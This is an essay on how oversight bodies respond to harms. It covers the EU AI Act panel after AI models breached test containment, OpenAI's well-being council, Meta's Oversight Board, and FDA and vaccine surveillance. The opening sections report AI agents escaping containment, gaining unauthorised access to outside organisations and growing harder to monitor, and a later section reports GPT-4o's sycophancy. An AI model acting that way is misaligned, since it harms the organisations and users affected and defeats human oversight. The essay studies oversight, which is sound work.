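By 28 July OpenAI had shut down the internal prototype that led the attack. It said in its August report that it had also improved its monitoring of agents under test. The other model it named, GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped being its flagship in September.

The panel therefore could not have helped contain the breach, and advice about the two models would have been of limited use by October. Three months after the incident, it could still usefully ask how companies isolate models during tests, who watches them, and how soon somebody would notice an escape, because those questions apply equally to the next model.

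### Whether an alert would have helped

There is no public sign that the panel has issued a qualified alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's work on the incidents since October and does not mention an alert. The panel may have issued one without announcing it, because the regulation does not explicitly list alerts among the documents the secretariat must publish.

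If the panel had sent an alert on 2 August, when the Commission's powers began, its members would have had 12 days after OpenAI's admission to draft it and vote on it, which would have been quick for a committee of 60. The AI Office would then have had to decide by 16 August, 54 days before the special meeting, unless it asked for more information.

However, an alert might not have changed much. In late August the Commission sent more than 30 AI companies requests for information about their safety and security measures, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters story. An alert in early August might have brought these requests forward by about two weeks at most. It could have saved more time if it had led the Commission to ask about the breach in these requests, since the detailed questions about incidents came later.

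The panel may also have doubted whether the case met the conditions for an alert. The prototype was for internal use only, and months later the Commission was still trying to find out whether the agents had affected organisations in the EU. But OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the panel needed only reason to suspect a risk. Perhaps the simplest explanation is that the panel thought an alert unnecessary because the AI Office already knew about the incident. Alerts are most valuable when experts see a danger that officials have missed, and the technology press had widely reported this one by 21 July.

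The AI Office also runs a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build on their models. Employees who know of a concealed breach can report it directly to the office, without needing the support of 31 experts.

The AI Office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who sits on the panel. This should help the two bodies exchange information between meetings. It also puts Abate in an awkward position, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* bars members from taking instructions from anyone in their panel work, and the panel uses alerts to ask the AI Office to act.

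### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic came under scrutiny for a similar problem, after one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests in the summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which is based partly on a Euronews report, states that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

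Virkkunen told the panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether they run the models in environments the models cannot break out of.

After the special meeting, the panel contributed questions to the requests the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had also asked about signs that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The panel had discussed that subject in October, so the question may have come from its members.

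The panel's questions reached the companies between 80 and 126 days after OpenAI admitted its role. The European Commission's account does not separate the panel's questions from the AI Office's own, so it is hard to judge how much the experts added. The request for information about every breach of containment could be the most useful, because until then the public knew mainly about incidents that companies had chosen to disclose or that victims had noticed.

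On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time. The AI Office told members about its enforcement work and where it needed scientific advice, and invited them to suggest topics. The members discussed the scope of their first work on subjects including model evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control. More than four months after the breach, the panel was still deciding what its main work on loss of control would be. That is normal for a committee in its first year, but five flagship models had come out since OpenAI's admission.

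### Whether formal investigations have opened

By 4 December, 136 days after OpenAI's admission, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, although some news reports in October had described it as already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report of 4 December that proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

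If the Commission goes ahead, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but it may first have to show that the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covers such failures, and a faster panel or an earlier alert would not have settled that question.

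Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, want the Commission to go further than asking questions. In an open letter that Uuk describes, they urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the EU needs the capacity to check what developers declare about themselves, because the strictest obligations depend on those declarations.

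Panel members could do some of that checking, since the Commission may appoint them to evaluate models. The AI Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation, and the Board does not expect to meet again until early March. Unless officials can consult the Board between meetings, experts might not examine a model until nearly eight months after the attack on Hugging Face.

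## What company advisory councils have changed

The EU's experts had to wait for the Commission to question OpenAI. A company's own advisers can avoid that delay, because the company can show them a product before release and hear their views in the same meeting. OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which advises on how ChatGPT affects users' mental health, is a good test of how much this access helps.

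### The warnings before the council existed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents later sued OpenAI. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) describes their complaint, which alleges that the company's automated systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, and the system had recognised injuries in photographs he uploaded.

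If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI's software detected signs of distress weeks before the teenager's death, but nobody followed up. Outside experts could not have noticed the signs because the conversations were private. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported the company's reply that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

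Later that April, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT too agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced it to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal, a score used in training to make some answers more likely. It came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

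OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread complaints from users, AI experts and former executives. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that he had already heard from several journalists who wanted to cover the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up.

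The earliest warning about the update came from inside OpenAI, and public complaints followed within days of the release. An expert council might have helped before the release, when the company had to choose between its testers' doubts and its favourable figures. On 2 May, without a council's help, OpenAI concluded that it should block future releases over concerns like these even if the figures looked good, and promised to do so.

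### From lawsuit to launch

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI announced that it was convening a group of experts in mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction. It published the post on 4 August, 22 days before the Raines sued, so the council was not a response to their lawsuit. In the same post, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

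The lawsuit affected what OpenAI told the public. The Raines' lawyers said they would prove that the company had rushed its chatbot to market (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). On the day of the filing, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that recent cases had led it to publish sooner than planned. A week later it promised parental controls within a month. The Raines had asked the court to order such controls, but OpenAI said it had started building them earlier in the year.

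In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they tested for harm before and after release, made money from users' engagement and enforced age limits (FTC, 2025). An advisory council would want the same information but has no power to demand it.

OpenAI introduced the council on 14 October, 172 days after it finished rolling out the GPT-4o update.

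| Date | Event | Who gave the warning or took the decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A teenager's conversations show signs of distress, according to a later lawsuit | OpenAI's automated systems |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases the GPT-4o update and reverses it | Expert testers, then users, outside experts and journalists |
| 4 August 2025 | OpenAI announces that it is forming an advisory group | OpenAI |
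| 26 August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue | Litigants |
| September 2025 | The FTC questions seven companies | Regulator |
| 14 October 2025 | OpenAI introduces the council | OpenAI |
| January 2026 | The council opposes adult mode | Council |
| March 2026 | OpenAI shelves adult mode | OpenAI, under pressure from several groups |

### The council's work on safeguards

The eight original members came from psychology, psychiatry, public health and human-computer interaction, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. They held their first session in person the week before the announcement. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings but did not say how often.

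The clearest evidence that advisory councils influence companies comes from OpenAI's parental controls. OpenAI consulted some members of its council individually before formally launching it. They helped the company decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and their comments changed the tone of those messages. These changes are modest, but the wording of such a message could affect how a frightened parent responds.

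The council also worked on a feature that lets adult users name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user may need support. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) credits both the council and the company's Global Physician Network, a pool of more than 250 doctors, but doesn't describe what each contributed.

OpenAI reported a much larger improvement only 13 days after introducing the council. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that an update to ChatGPT's default model, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%. The council had eight members and had just held its first session, so it can't have contributed much to this result. The clinicians who worked directly on how the model answered seem to have had the most measurable effect.

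### The adult mode dispute

Hours after OpenAI introduced its council, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. He had not warned his employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Within two days he was defending the plan against critics (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

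OpenAI first scheduled this "adult mode" for December 2025, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. In January the company briefed the council on the plan, and the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to get access. One member mentioned users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead despite the members' concerns.

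The council's January meeting came before the launch only because OpenAI had missed its December launch date. Otherwise, the council would have objected to a product that people were already using.

The members had good reason to worry about minors. OpenAI estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, and at one point the software mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have misclassified about 12 million of them. OpenAI replied that its software met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

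In early March, OpenAI delayed adult mode again. In a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, it said it was prioritizing work that mattered to more users, and repeated that it believed in "treating adults like adults". Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely, saying it would first carry out long-term research into sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that adult mode still had no launch date, and there is no sign that OpenAI has launched it since.

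### How much credit the council deserves

The council identified serious risks in adult mode before it reached any users. OpenAI's employees had also flagged compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content and the loss of real relationships, and the lawsuits had already made emotional dependence a familiar danger. Nobody can check the council's prediction about dependence, because OpenAI never released adult mode.

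The advisers' influence is harder to establish, because OpenAI was also under other pressures. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists them, drawing on a Financial Times report. Engineers had difficulty getting models that had learned to avoid sexual content to produce it reliably. Models trained on sexual material also described illegal acts, which the engineers struggled to filter out. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with little commercial upside, and The Next Web thinks this objection may have been decisive.

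OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it told investors that these were among the main risks to its business. The FTC inquiry was another reason for caution, though no account of the decision shows that the inquiry changed anyone's mind. In the same week, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, its video app, as part of a retreat from side projects. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP story, and Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* both attribute the opposition to employees and investors.

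The best argument that the council influenced OpenAI is the research the company promised in March. Emotional attachment, one of the council's main objections in January, was one of the two subjects OpenAI said it had to study before deciding. The council's warning also leaked to the press shortly before OpenAI shelved the plan. The coverage may have made the company's position harder to defend, and so given the advice more weight than it had in the meeting.

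The council probably added to the pressure on OpenAI, but its advice alone didn't stop adult mode. The council objected unanimously in January, and the company was still planning a launch in March. The technical trouble, the lawsuits and the investors' doubts might well have produced the same result without the council.

This makes the case unusual among those in earlier sections. The advice delay was close to zero, because the experts gave their opinion directly to the company that could act on it. Meeting more often would have made little difference, since OpenAI had already decided to go ahead.

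### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave outside experts the power to overturn its decisions to remove or keep individual posts. OpenAI's council has no such power. Meta's Oversight Board took its first cases in 2020, and its rulings on posts are binding unless carrying them out would break the law. Meta can reject the Board's recommendations on wider policy, but it has to respond to them publicly within 60 days.

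Meta's Oversight Board can take up to 90 days to decide a normal case. Under rules it announced in 2023, it can decide urgent cases within 30 days, and in as little as 48 hours. It decided 53 cases in 2023, up from 12 in 2022, partly because it introduced short summary decisions for cases in which Meta had already admitted a mistake. Users sent it about 400,000 appeals in 2023, so it decided roughly one case for every 7,500 appeals.

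The Board first used its urgent procedure in December 2023, for two posts about the war between Israel and Hamas. It decided both within 12 days, but Meta had restored the posts before the rulings came out. A 12-day review would still have been too slow for the GPT-4o update.

Binding power can still matter when a decision comes late. Facebook suspended Donald Trump's account in January 2021 and referred the case to the Board two weeks later. The Board took 104 days to rule. It upheld the suspension but told Facebook it could not leave it indefinite, and the company then set a two-year limit. There is no comparable case in which OpenAI's council made the company change a decision.

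However, the Board can overturn Meta's decisions on particular posts but cannot make Meta change its general policies. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board complained in April that the company had announced these changes hastily and departed from its usual procedure.

This model would be difficult to apply to a chatbot. A post stays the same while a board considers it, and many posts raise similar questions. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so a ruling on one answer would fix very little. A board with similar power over ChatGPT would need to rule on whole features or model updates, which would mean an AI company giving up much more control than Meta did.

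### Membership, agenda and information

A company saves time by choosing its own advisers. OpenAI introduced its council 71 days after announcing that it was forming one, whereas the EU took 350 days to recruit its scientific panel. A company can also call a meeting without public notice and show members confidential plans.

A company that controls a council can also end it quickly. On 26 March 2019, Google announced an eight-member council on AI ethics, which was to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove council member Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. An open nomination process might have exposed the disagreement earlier, though it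 would have taken longer.

OpenAI's council has lasted, but a later version of its launch page lists only six members. Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford no longer appear. The page gives no reason, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two left over a disagreement, for personal reasons or at the company's request.

OpenAI also decides what to bring to the council and when. It has not published rules that would let members call a meeting, see particular data or release their advice. It promised to share the results of the council's work, but the public learned about the January objection from a newspaper. Meta's Board is more independent because it publishes its decisions and Meta pays for it through a separate trust, so the company cannot simply stop paying a member whose ruling it dislikes.

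Companies have a reasonable case for keeping councils advisory. OpenAI argued in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that its council would supply current research and a broad view of well-being, that the company's physicians would supply specialist medical knowledge, and that both could help it set priorities and design safeguards. OpenAI would remain accountable for its choices. This division makes sense because eight part-time advisers cannot run a product or take responsibility for everything it does. A company may also share unfinished plans more readily with people who will keep them private.

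But a company that remains accountable should be able to explain why it rejected unanimous advice. OpenAI could do this without giving its council a veto, by replying in public as Meta has to reply to its Oversight Board's recommendations. This would slow some decisions slightly, but outsiders could judge the council's influence without relying on leaks.

OpenAI can stop a release when its own staff object. In September 2026 it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. There is no public sign that the well-being council took part. Internal reviewers have an advantage over part-time advisers because they can test each version during development, and a release can depend on their approval.

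Outsiders who can use a product freely don't need the company to put a problem on the agenda. In October 2026, almost a year after OpenAI launched its council, the child safety group Common Sense Media published its tests of ChatGPT for Teens. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that the promised safeguards did not work as OpenAI had described. The group found failures in five key areas and called the product an unacceptable risk, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. OpenAI's council includes specialists in child development, but it is unclear whether the company asked them to test the product.

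## What medicine shows about committees and surveillance

Outsiders can compare the advice of OpenAI's council with the company's later decisions in only a handful of cases. They can make the same comparison in hundreds of cases in medicine, because the FDA's drug committees vote in public and the agency then announces its decisions. Medical researchers have also measured how long it takes to find problems with drugs, and statisticians have worked out how much checking data too often raises the risk of false alarms.

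### How often the FDA follows its advisers

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes they could compare with the agency's later action, 88% matched it. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports 85% agreement for 88 meetings. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), which covers devices as well as drugs, reports 78% for 376 voting meetings between 2008 and 2015.

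The FDA followed favourable committee votes more consistently than unfavourable ones. By November 2022 it had approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported, a median of 74 days after the vote. It had also approved a third of those that committees opposed, after a median of 700 days. New evidence may have appeared in the meantime, but the agency rarely asked its advisers to review it. Committees voted a second time on only eight drugs.

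A high rate of agreement does not prove that the committees changed the FDA's decisions. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may persuade the FDA, that they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or that officials may arrange the meeting to favour the answer they want. The same doubt arose over OpenAI's adult mode, and in the FDA's case even hundreds of examples cannot resolve it.

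The committees also spent little time on drugs already on sale. Only 28 of the 409 meetings, about two a year, included a vote on a safety action such as a new warning or a withdrawal, while more than half included a vote on whether to approve a new drug. The FDA mostly uses its advisers for a single decision before launch, when the company has finished its trials and the evidence will not change before the meeting.

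### Why the FDA calls fewer meetings

The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues studied 482 new drugs that the FDA approved over the same period. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reports that the share of these drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021.

The decline has since steepened. The FDA held 14 committee meetings of all kinds in 2025, down from 38 in 2024 (Lawrence, 2026, *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*). No committee discussed an individual drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*. By July 2026 a committee was again voting on individual treatments, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*).

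Speed was one of the reasons officials gave. A senior FDA official told reporters in March 2026 that advisory committees "are slow" and costly, and that members did not do their homework. The chief executive of one drug company told BioSpace that the agency's own reviewers often reach a firm answer long before anyone can arrange a public meeting.

There is some evidence for this. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the FDA invited an average of 29 members to each of 17 meetings on opioids, and staff have to check every member for financial conflicts. Companies also spend heavily on preparation. The eye-drug company Sydnexis told Lawrence that the FDA instructed it in July 2025 to prepare for a September meeting, then cancelled the meeting in August, after the company had spent millions on consultants and rehearsals.

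But the FDA did not become more predictable when it held fewer advisory committee meetings. It overruled three of the seven committee votes in 2025, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024 (BioSpace, *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, citing the investment bank Jefferies). Seven votes is a very small sample, but the FDA's record is still a warning for AI committees, since an agency that decides when a committee meets can respond to complaints that the committee is slow by not convening it. Richard Pazdur, who left the FDA in December 2025 after 26 years, argued that public meetings matter most when politicians may be interfering in scientific decisions.

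### How long drug problems take to surface

Clinical trials before approval usually involve a few thousand people for a limited time, so they miss rare or delayed harms. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had a serious safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on an American label) or a formal safety announcement. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years.

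A newer study found a shorter delay but used a wider definition of a safety action. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, studied 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early on provisional evidence. The agency later took a safety action on 69% of them, after a median of 2.2 years, but most of these actions were ordinary label warnings that Downing and colleagues would not have counted. The agency took safety actions on 92% of the drugs whose makers had to include safety analyses in their follow-up studies, and on 62% of the others. Perhaps the FDA required these analyses where it already had worries. People probably also found more problems because they were looking for them.

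Harmful drugs stayed on the market both because the harm took time to notice and because regulators and companies took time to act on it. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, measured the two delays separately. For drugs launched after 1960, the first report of the harm appeared a median of 4 years after launch, and the first withdrawal came a median of 3 years after that report. First reports came sooner for more recent drugs, but regulators and companies did not act correspondingly faster in response. This suggests that better detection does little by itself if nobody has a deadline to act on it.

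A safety signal is information suggesting a possible new link between a medicine and a harm. In *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022) looked at 603 signals that the FDA had found in its database of reported side effects from 2008 to 2019. The agency had resolved about two-thirds of them by the end of 2021, and 78% of the resolved signals led to regulatory action (HealthDay, 2022). But most took three years or more to resolve, and the law sets no strict deadline (Fronteras Desk, *Study raises concerns about FDA evidence and transparency*).

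### Spontaneous reports and active surveillance

The database Dhodapkar and colleagues studied consists of spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and companies send in when they suspect a medicine has caused harm. Anyone can report something that nobody thought to look for, and the system covers the whole country cheaply. But many cases go unreported, and the reports do not show how many people took the drug without trouble, so officials cannot use them to calculate how often a drug causes harm.

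Reports can also arrive late. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* estimates that a known muscle-damaging effect of the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin would have shown up in the FDA's data four to seven months earlier if every report had arrived within 15 days.

In active surveillance, staff regularly search the medical records of a defined population and count how often an illness occurs in people who did and did not receive a product. The number of people in each group provides the denominator for calculating rates. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs one such system for vaccines, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which covers about 3% of Americans. The FDA has a larger one called Sentinel. Active systems detect only the illnesses that someone has chosen to count, and they can miss very rare ones because they cover only part of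 the population.

Two American vaccines show how expert committees and surveillance work together. In both cases the committee was the CDC's Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a standing panel that recommends who should receive each vaccine.

| | Rotavirus vaccine | Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| FDA allows use | 31 August 1998 | 27 February 2021 |
| Officials recommend a halt | 16 July 1999 (day 319) | 13 April 2021 (day 45) |
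| Case reports at that point | 15 | 6 |
| Doses given by then | About 1.5 million | About 6.8 million |
| Committee votes | 22 October 1999 (day 417) | 23 April 2021 (day 55) |
| Result | Committee withdraws its recommendation | Use resumes with a warning |

### The rotavirus vaccine

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the trials of the first American vaccine, RotaShield, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. So did one of about 4,600 who received a placebo. The difference could easily have been chance, and the committee's members did not detect the problem. But the vaccine's label listed the condition as a possible side effect, and the committee asked for surveillance after launch, so other people knew to look for it.

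By 7 July 1999, the national database of spontaneous reports had received 15 cases. The CDC calculated that, with 1.5 million doses given, 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition within a week of a dose even if the vaccine were harmless. The count alone was therefore unremarkable, but officials were worried because they assumed that doctors had reported only some of the cases, and because 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

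They turned to the records of a large health provider in northern California. The rate of intussusception there was 125 cases per 100,000 infant-years among vaccinated infants and 45 among unvaccinated infants, but the difference was based on so few cases that it too might have been due to chance. The CDC nevertheless recommended suspending use of the vaccine until November while researchers carried out a larger study in 19 states, which found a clear link. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in mid-October, and the committee withdrew its recommendation a week later.

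The committee voted 98 days after officials suspended vaccination, so the delay harmed few if any infants. Later estimates put the risk at about one extra case for every 10,000 vaccinated infants. A trial with 10,000 vaccinated infants would have produced, on average, only about one extra case, so the trials could not settle whether the vaccine raised the risk.

Caution also did harm. Rotavirus killed few American children but hundreds of thousands a year in poorer countries, where the vaccine would probably have prevented far more deaths than it caused. American infants had no other rotavirus vaccine until 2006. The makers of the next two vaccines each tested theirs on more than 60,000 infants, and active surveillance later detected a much smaller risk from one of them, about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses. Doctors still use both because this time regulators could measure the risk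 and compare it with the benefit.

### The Johnson & Johnson pause

In spring 2021, American officials received six reports of women aged 18 to 48 who had developed blood clots in the brain together with a low platelet count, 6 to 13 days after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. The combination is very strange because platelets help blood to clot. It was so rare before the pandemic that six cases among 6.8 million doses were alarming, whereas 15 cases of intussusception among 1.5 million doses were ambiguous. Doctors and officials also knew what to look for because European regulators had linked AstraZeneca's similar vaccine to the same condition a week earlier.

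The CDC and FDA recommended a pause on 13 April, and the committee met the next day. A fast warning mattered even to people who had already received the vaccine, because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make this kind worse.

The committee did not vote at that meeting because members wanted more data. When they met again on 23 April, officials had confirmed 15 cases, including three deaths, among almost 8 million doses. The risk was about seven cases per million doses for women under 50 and less than one per million for older women. The committee voted 10 to 4, with one abstention, to resume use, and officials lifted the pause that day. In December, after more cases and deaths, the committee advised people to choose other vaccines where they could.

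Active surveillance could hardly have found this problem first. If the Vaccine Safety Datalink covered 3% of the recipients, the expected number of cases among them by 23 April was less than half a case. This is probably common with rare harms. Dhodapkar and colleagues examined signals from 2014 and 2015 and found that published research supported only about a third of the FDA's actions and that no public Sentinel assessment supported any, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The FDA may have had unpublished evidence, but much of the detection still seems to depend on spontaneous reports.

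Critics of the pause feared that it would put people off vaccination. In a KFF poll soon afterwards, fewer than half of American adults were confident that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe. That loss of confidence may have reflected the risk itself as much as the pause.

The committee could meet within about a day because most of the work was already under way. The law required health workers to report serious illness after vaccination. Permanent staff had collected and checked the cases, and a safety subgroup of the committee had reviewed data about weekly since the vaccination campaign began. The EU's AI panel, which took 80 days to meet after OpenAI's admission, had no comparable supply of data and no suspended product awaiting a decision.

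### Trial monitoring boards

Before a drug reaches the market, another kind of committee, the data monitoring board, watches over its trials. In most large trials, neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving the drug and who is receiving a placebo, and the company does not see the results by group until the end. The board, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians, sees those results while the trial is running. It might meet every six months to review the latest figures from an independent statistician, and it can recommend continuing, changing or stopping the trial.

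Boards stop trials for harm, for clear benefit, or because success has become very unlikely. A recent trial of AstraZeneca's cancer drug Truqap ended for the last reason, after an outside board concluded it would probably fail, according to BioSpace.

The best-known case of harm is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose board found in April 1989 that two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths. In the 1980s many American doctors prescribed them to people who had survived a heart attack and had irregular heartbeats. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, and doctors assumed this would prevent sudden deaths. After an average of ten months in the trial, 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. Individual doctors could not have noticed the increase, because heart patients often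 die suddenly and no single death looked suspicious.

These boards are part-time and periodic, yet they work well. They have a defined question and a comparison group, and somebody prepares their data. They also see information that the company does not, whereas OpenAI has information that its council does not see.

### The cost of looking often

A board that wants to catch harm early should look at the data often, but each look adds another chance of a false alarm. Researchers conventionally treat a result as significant if a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The 5% applies to a single test. Suppose a drug has no effect, and a board tests the accumulating data several times at the 5% level and raises the alarm at the first significant result. The table shows how the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests, and the stricter level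 that would bring it back to 5%.

| Number of equally spaced looks | Chance of a false alarm at the 5% level | Level needed at each look to keep the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

If the looks were independent, five of them would give at least one false alarm 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of the time. The true figure is 14% because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. The false alarm rate rises more slowly with further looks but never stops rising, and a board that tested forever at the 5% level would eventually raise a false alarm about any harmless drug.

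The stricter levels in the last column come from a method that the statistician Stuart Pocock published in 1977, which uses the same level at every look. Many boards prefer a scheme by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, which requires overwhelming evidence at first and relaxes later. With five looks, the first requires a result that chance would produce only about once in 200,000 trials, but the last can use a level of 4.1%, almost as lenient as a single test. This suits a board that doesn't want to stop a promising trial because of results from a few early patients.

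Both schemes originally required the board to fix the number of looks in advance. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed this restriction. Under their method, statisticians draw a curve before the trial starts that shows how much of the 5% false-alarm risk the board may have used by the time a given share of the data has arrived. The board can then add a meeting by using some of the remaining risk. A committee can therefore meet on an irregular schedule and still control its false alarms, as long as it does not choose a date because the results look interesting.

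Vaccine surveillance takes this further, with weekly checks. Staff compare c, the number of cases of an illness observed so far, with μ, the number expected by chance. When c is larger than μ, they calculate c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ), which measures how much better a raised risk explains the data than chance does. They raise the alarm if this score passes a threshold. For surveillance that will run until ten cases would be expected by chance, a threshold of about 3.5 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% over the whole period, however often they look.

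For example, suppose the staff have expected three cases so far. In a one-off test, seven cases would be significant, since chance would produce at least seven only 3% of the time. But on the sequential test, seven cases score only 1.9 and eight score 2.8. The test raises an alarm at nine cases, which score 3.9. To be able to look every week, the staff must wait for two more cases, which is usually much better than waiting months for the next scheduled analysis.

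A false alarm does not have to lead to a withdrawal. In vaccine surveillance, staff first check for errors in the data, then compare the result with other records, and only then bring it to a committee. The strictness of the threshold should depend on what an alarm triggers. If an analyst only has to spend an afternoon checking records, a false alarm rate well above 5% may be acceptable.

### What carries over to AI

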